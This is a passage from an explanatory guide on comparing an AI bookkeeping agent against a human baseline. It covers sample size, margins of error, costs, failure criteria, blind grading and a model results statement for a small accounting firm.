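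The number of clients depends on how small a difference the firm needs to detect. Let *g* be the expected gap between the two success rates, and *d* the share of clients for which exactly one of the two workers succeeds. With *n* clients, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about

1.96 × √((*d* − *g*²)/*n*)

The firm guesses that *g* is 10% and *d* is 30%. A bookkeeper paid $40 an hour takes six hours to produce a set, and a senior accountant paid $80 an hour takes an hour to grade each of the two versions. Each client therefore adds $400 to the cost.

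| Clients tested | Margin of error | Cost of closing and grading |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±21 points | $10,000 |
| 50 | ±15 points | $20,000 |
| 100 | ±11 points | $40,000 |

If the agent is 10 points behind, a test with 25 clients couldn't rule out a gap of 31 points, which is over the 25-point limit. With 50 clients, the result would be borderline. The firm chooses all 100. Practice sets add $4,800 and a second grading of 20 sets adds $1,600, bringing the total to about $46,000, not counting the agent's running costs.

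The human baseline costs nearly two months of bookkeeping wages for these clients, which is a lot for a small firm. It makes more sense for a company that sells the agent to hundreds of firms, or for several firms that share the cost. They can also reuse the human results when a new agent comes out, as long as the tasks and criterion stay the same. The graders should regrade some of the old human sets alongside the new agent's work, in case they have become stricter.

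The firm needs to decide what counts as a human failure before the test starts. Late, missing and abandoned sets all count, because a new employee could let the firm down in the same ways. The firm excludes a client from the human results only if the client's papers make the task impossible, and it then excludes that client from the agent's results too. In this example, one bookkeeper quits on Wednesday with three sets unfinished. Those sets count as failures, and the firm also reports the success rate without them.

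To keep the grading blind, an assistant exports all 200 sets in the same format, removes names and time stamps, and shuffles them. At the end, the graders guess who produced each set, which shows whether the blinding worked. The assistant can also plant errors in a few extra sets to see how many the graders catch, but this overstates how well they catch real errors. For example, Poeltl and colleagues' AI judge missed 3% of planted violations but 11% of those in agents' real work.

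Suppose both the agent and the bookkeepers succeed on 50 clients, only the bookkeepers succeed on 20, only the agent on 10, and neither on the other 20. The bookkeepers' rate is 70% and the agent's is 60%. The firm's statement should contain enough for an outsider to judge the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, is a good guide to what to include. It covers how many people took part, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI system's. Evaluators who have no human baseline should explain why. The firm might write:

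> The agent closed 60 of 100 sets of accounts correctly and on time. Twenty temporary bookkeepers, hired at our usual wage, closed 70 of the same 100. The agent was 10 points behind, with a 95% interval from 21 points behind to 1 point ahead. It failed 1.3 times as often (interval 1.0 to 1.8). These intervals are slightly too narrow because each bookkeeper worked on five sets. Excluding three sets that one bookkeeper abandoned, the bookkeepers' rate was 72%. Graders did not know who had produced each set. The agent made four serious errors and the bookkeepers two, too few to compare. Neither invented any figures. The bookkeepers were new to these clients, so staff who know them would probably do better. The test cost about $46,000.

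The largest plausible gap, 21 points, is within the limit of 25, so the senior accountant could handle the extra corrections and the firm can use the agent. But the test can't show whether the agent makes serious errors more often than a bookkeeper would. Until the firm has more months of results, it should leave payroll taxes to a person and check every payment against the legal requirements.
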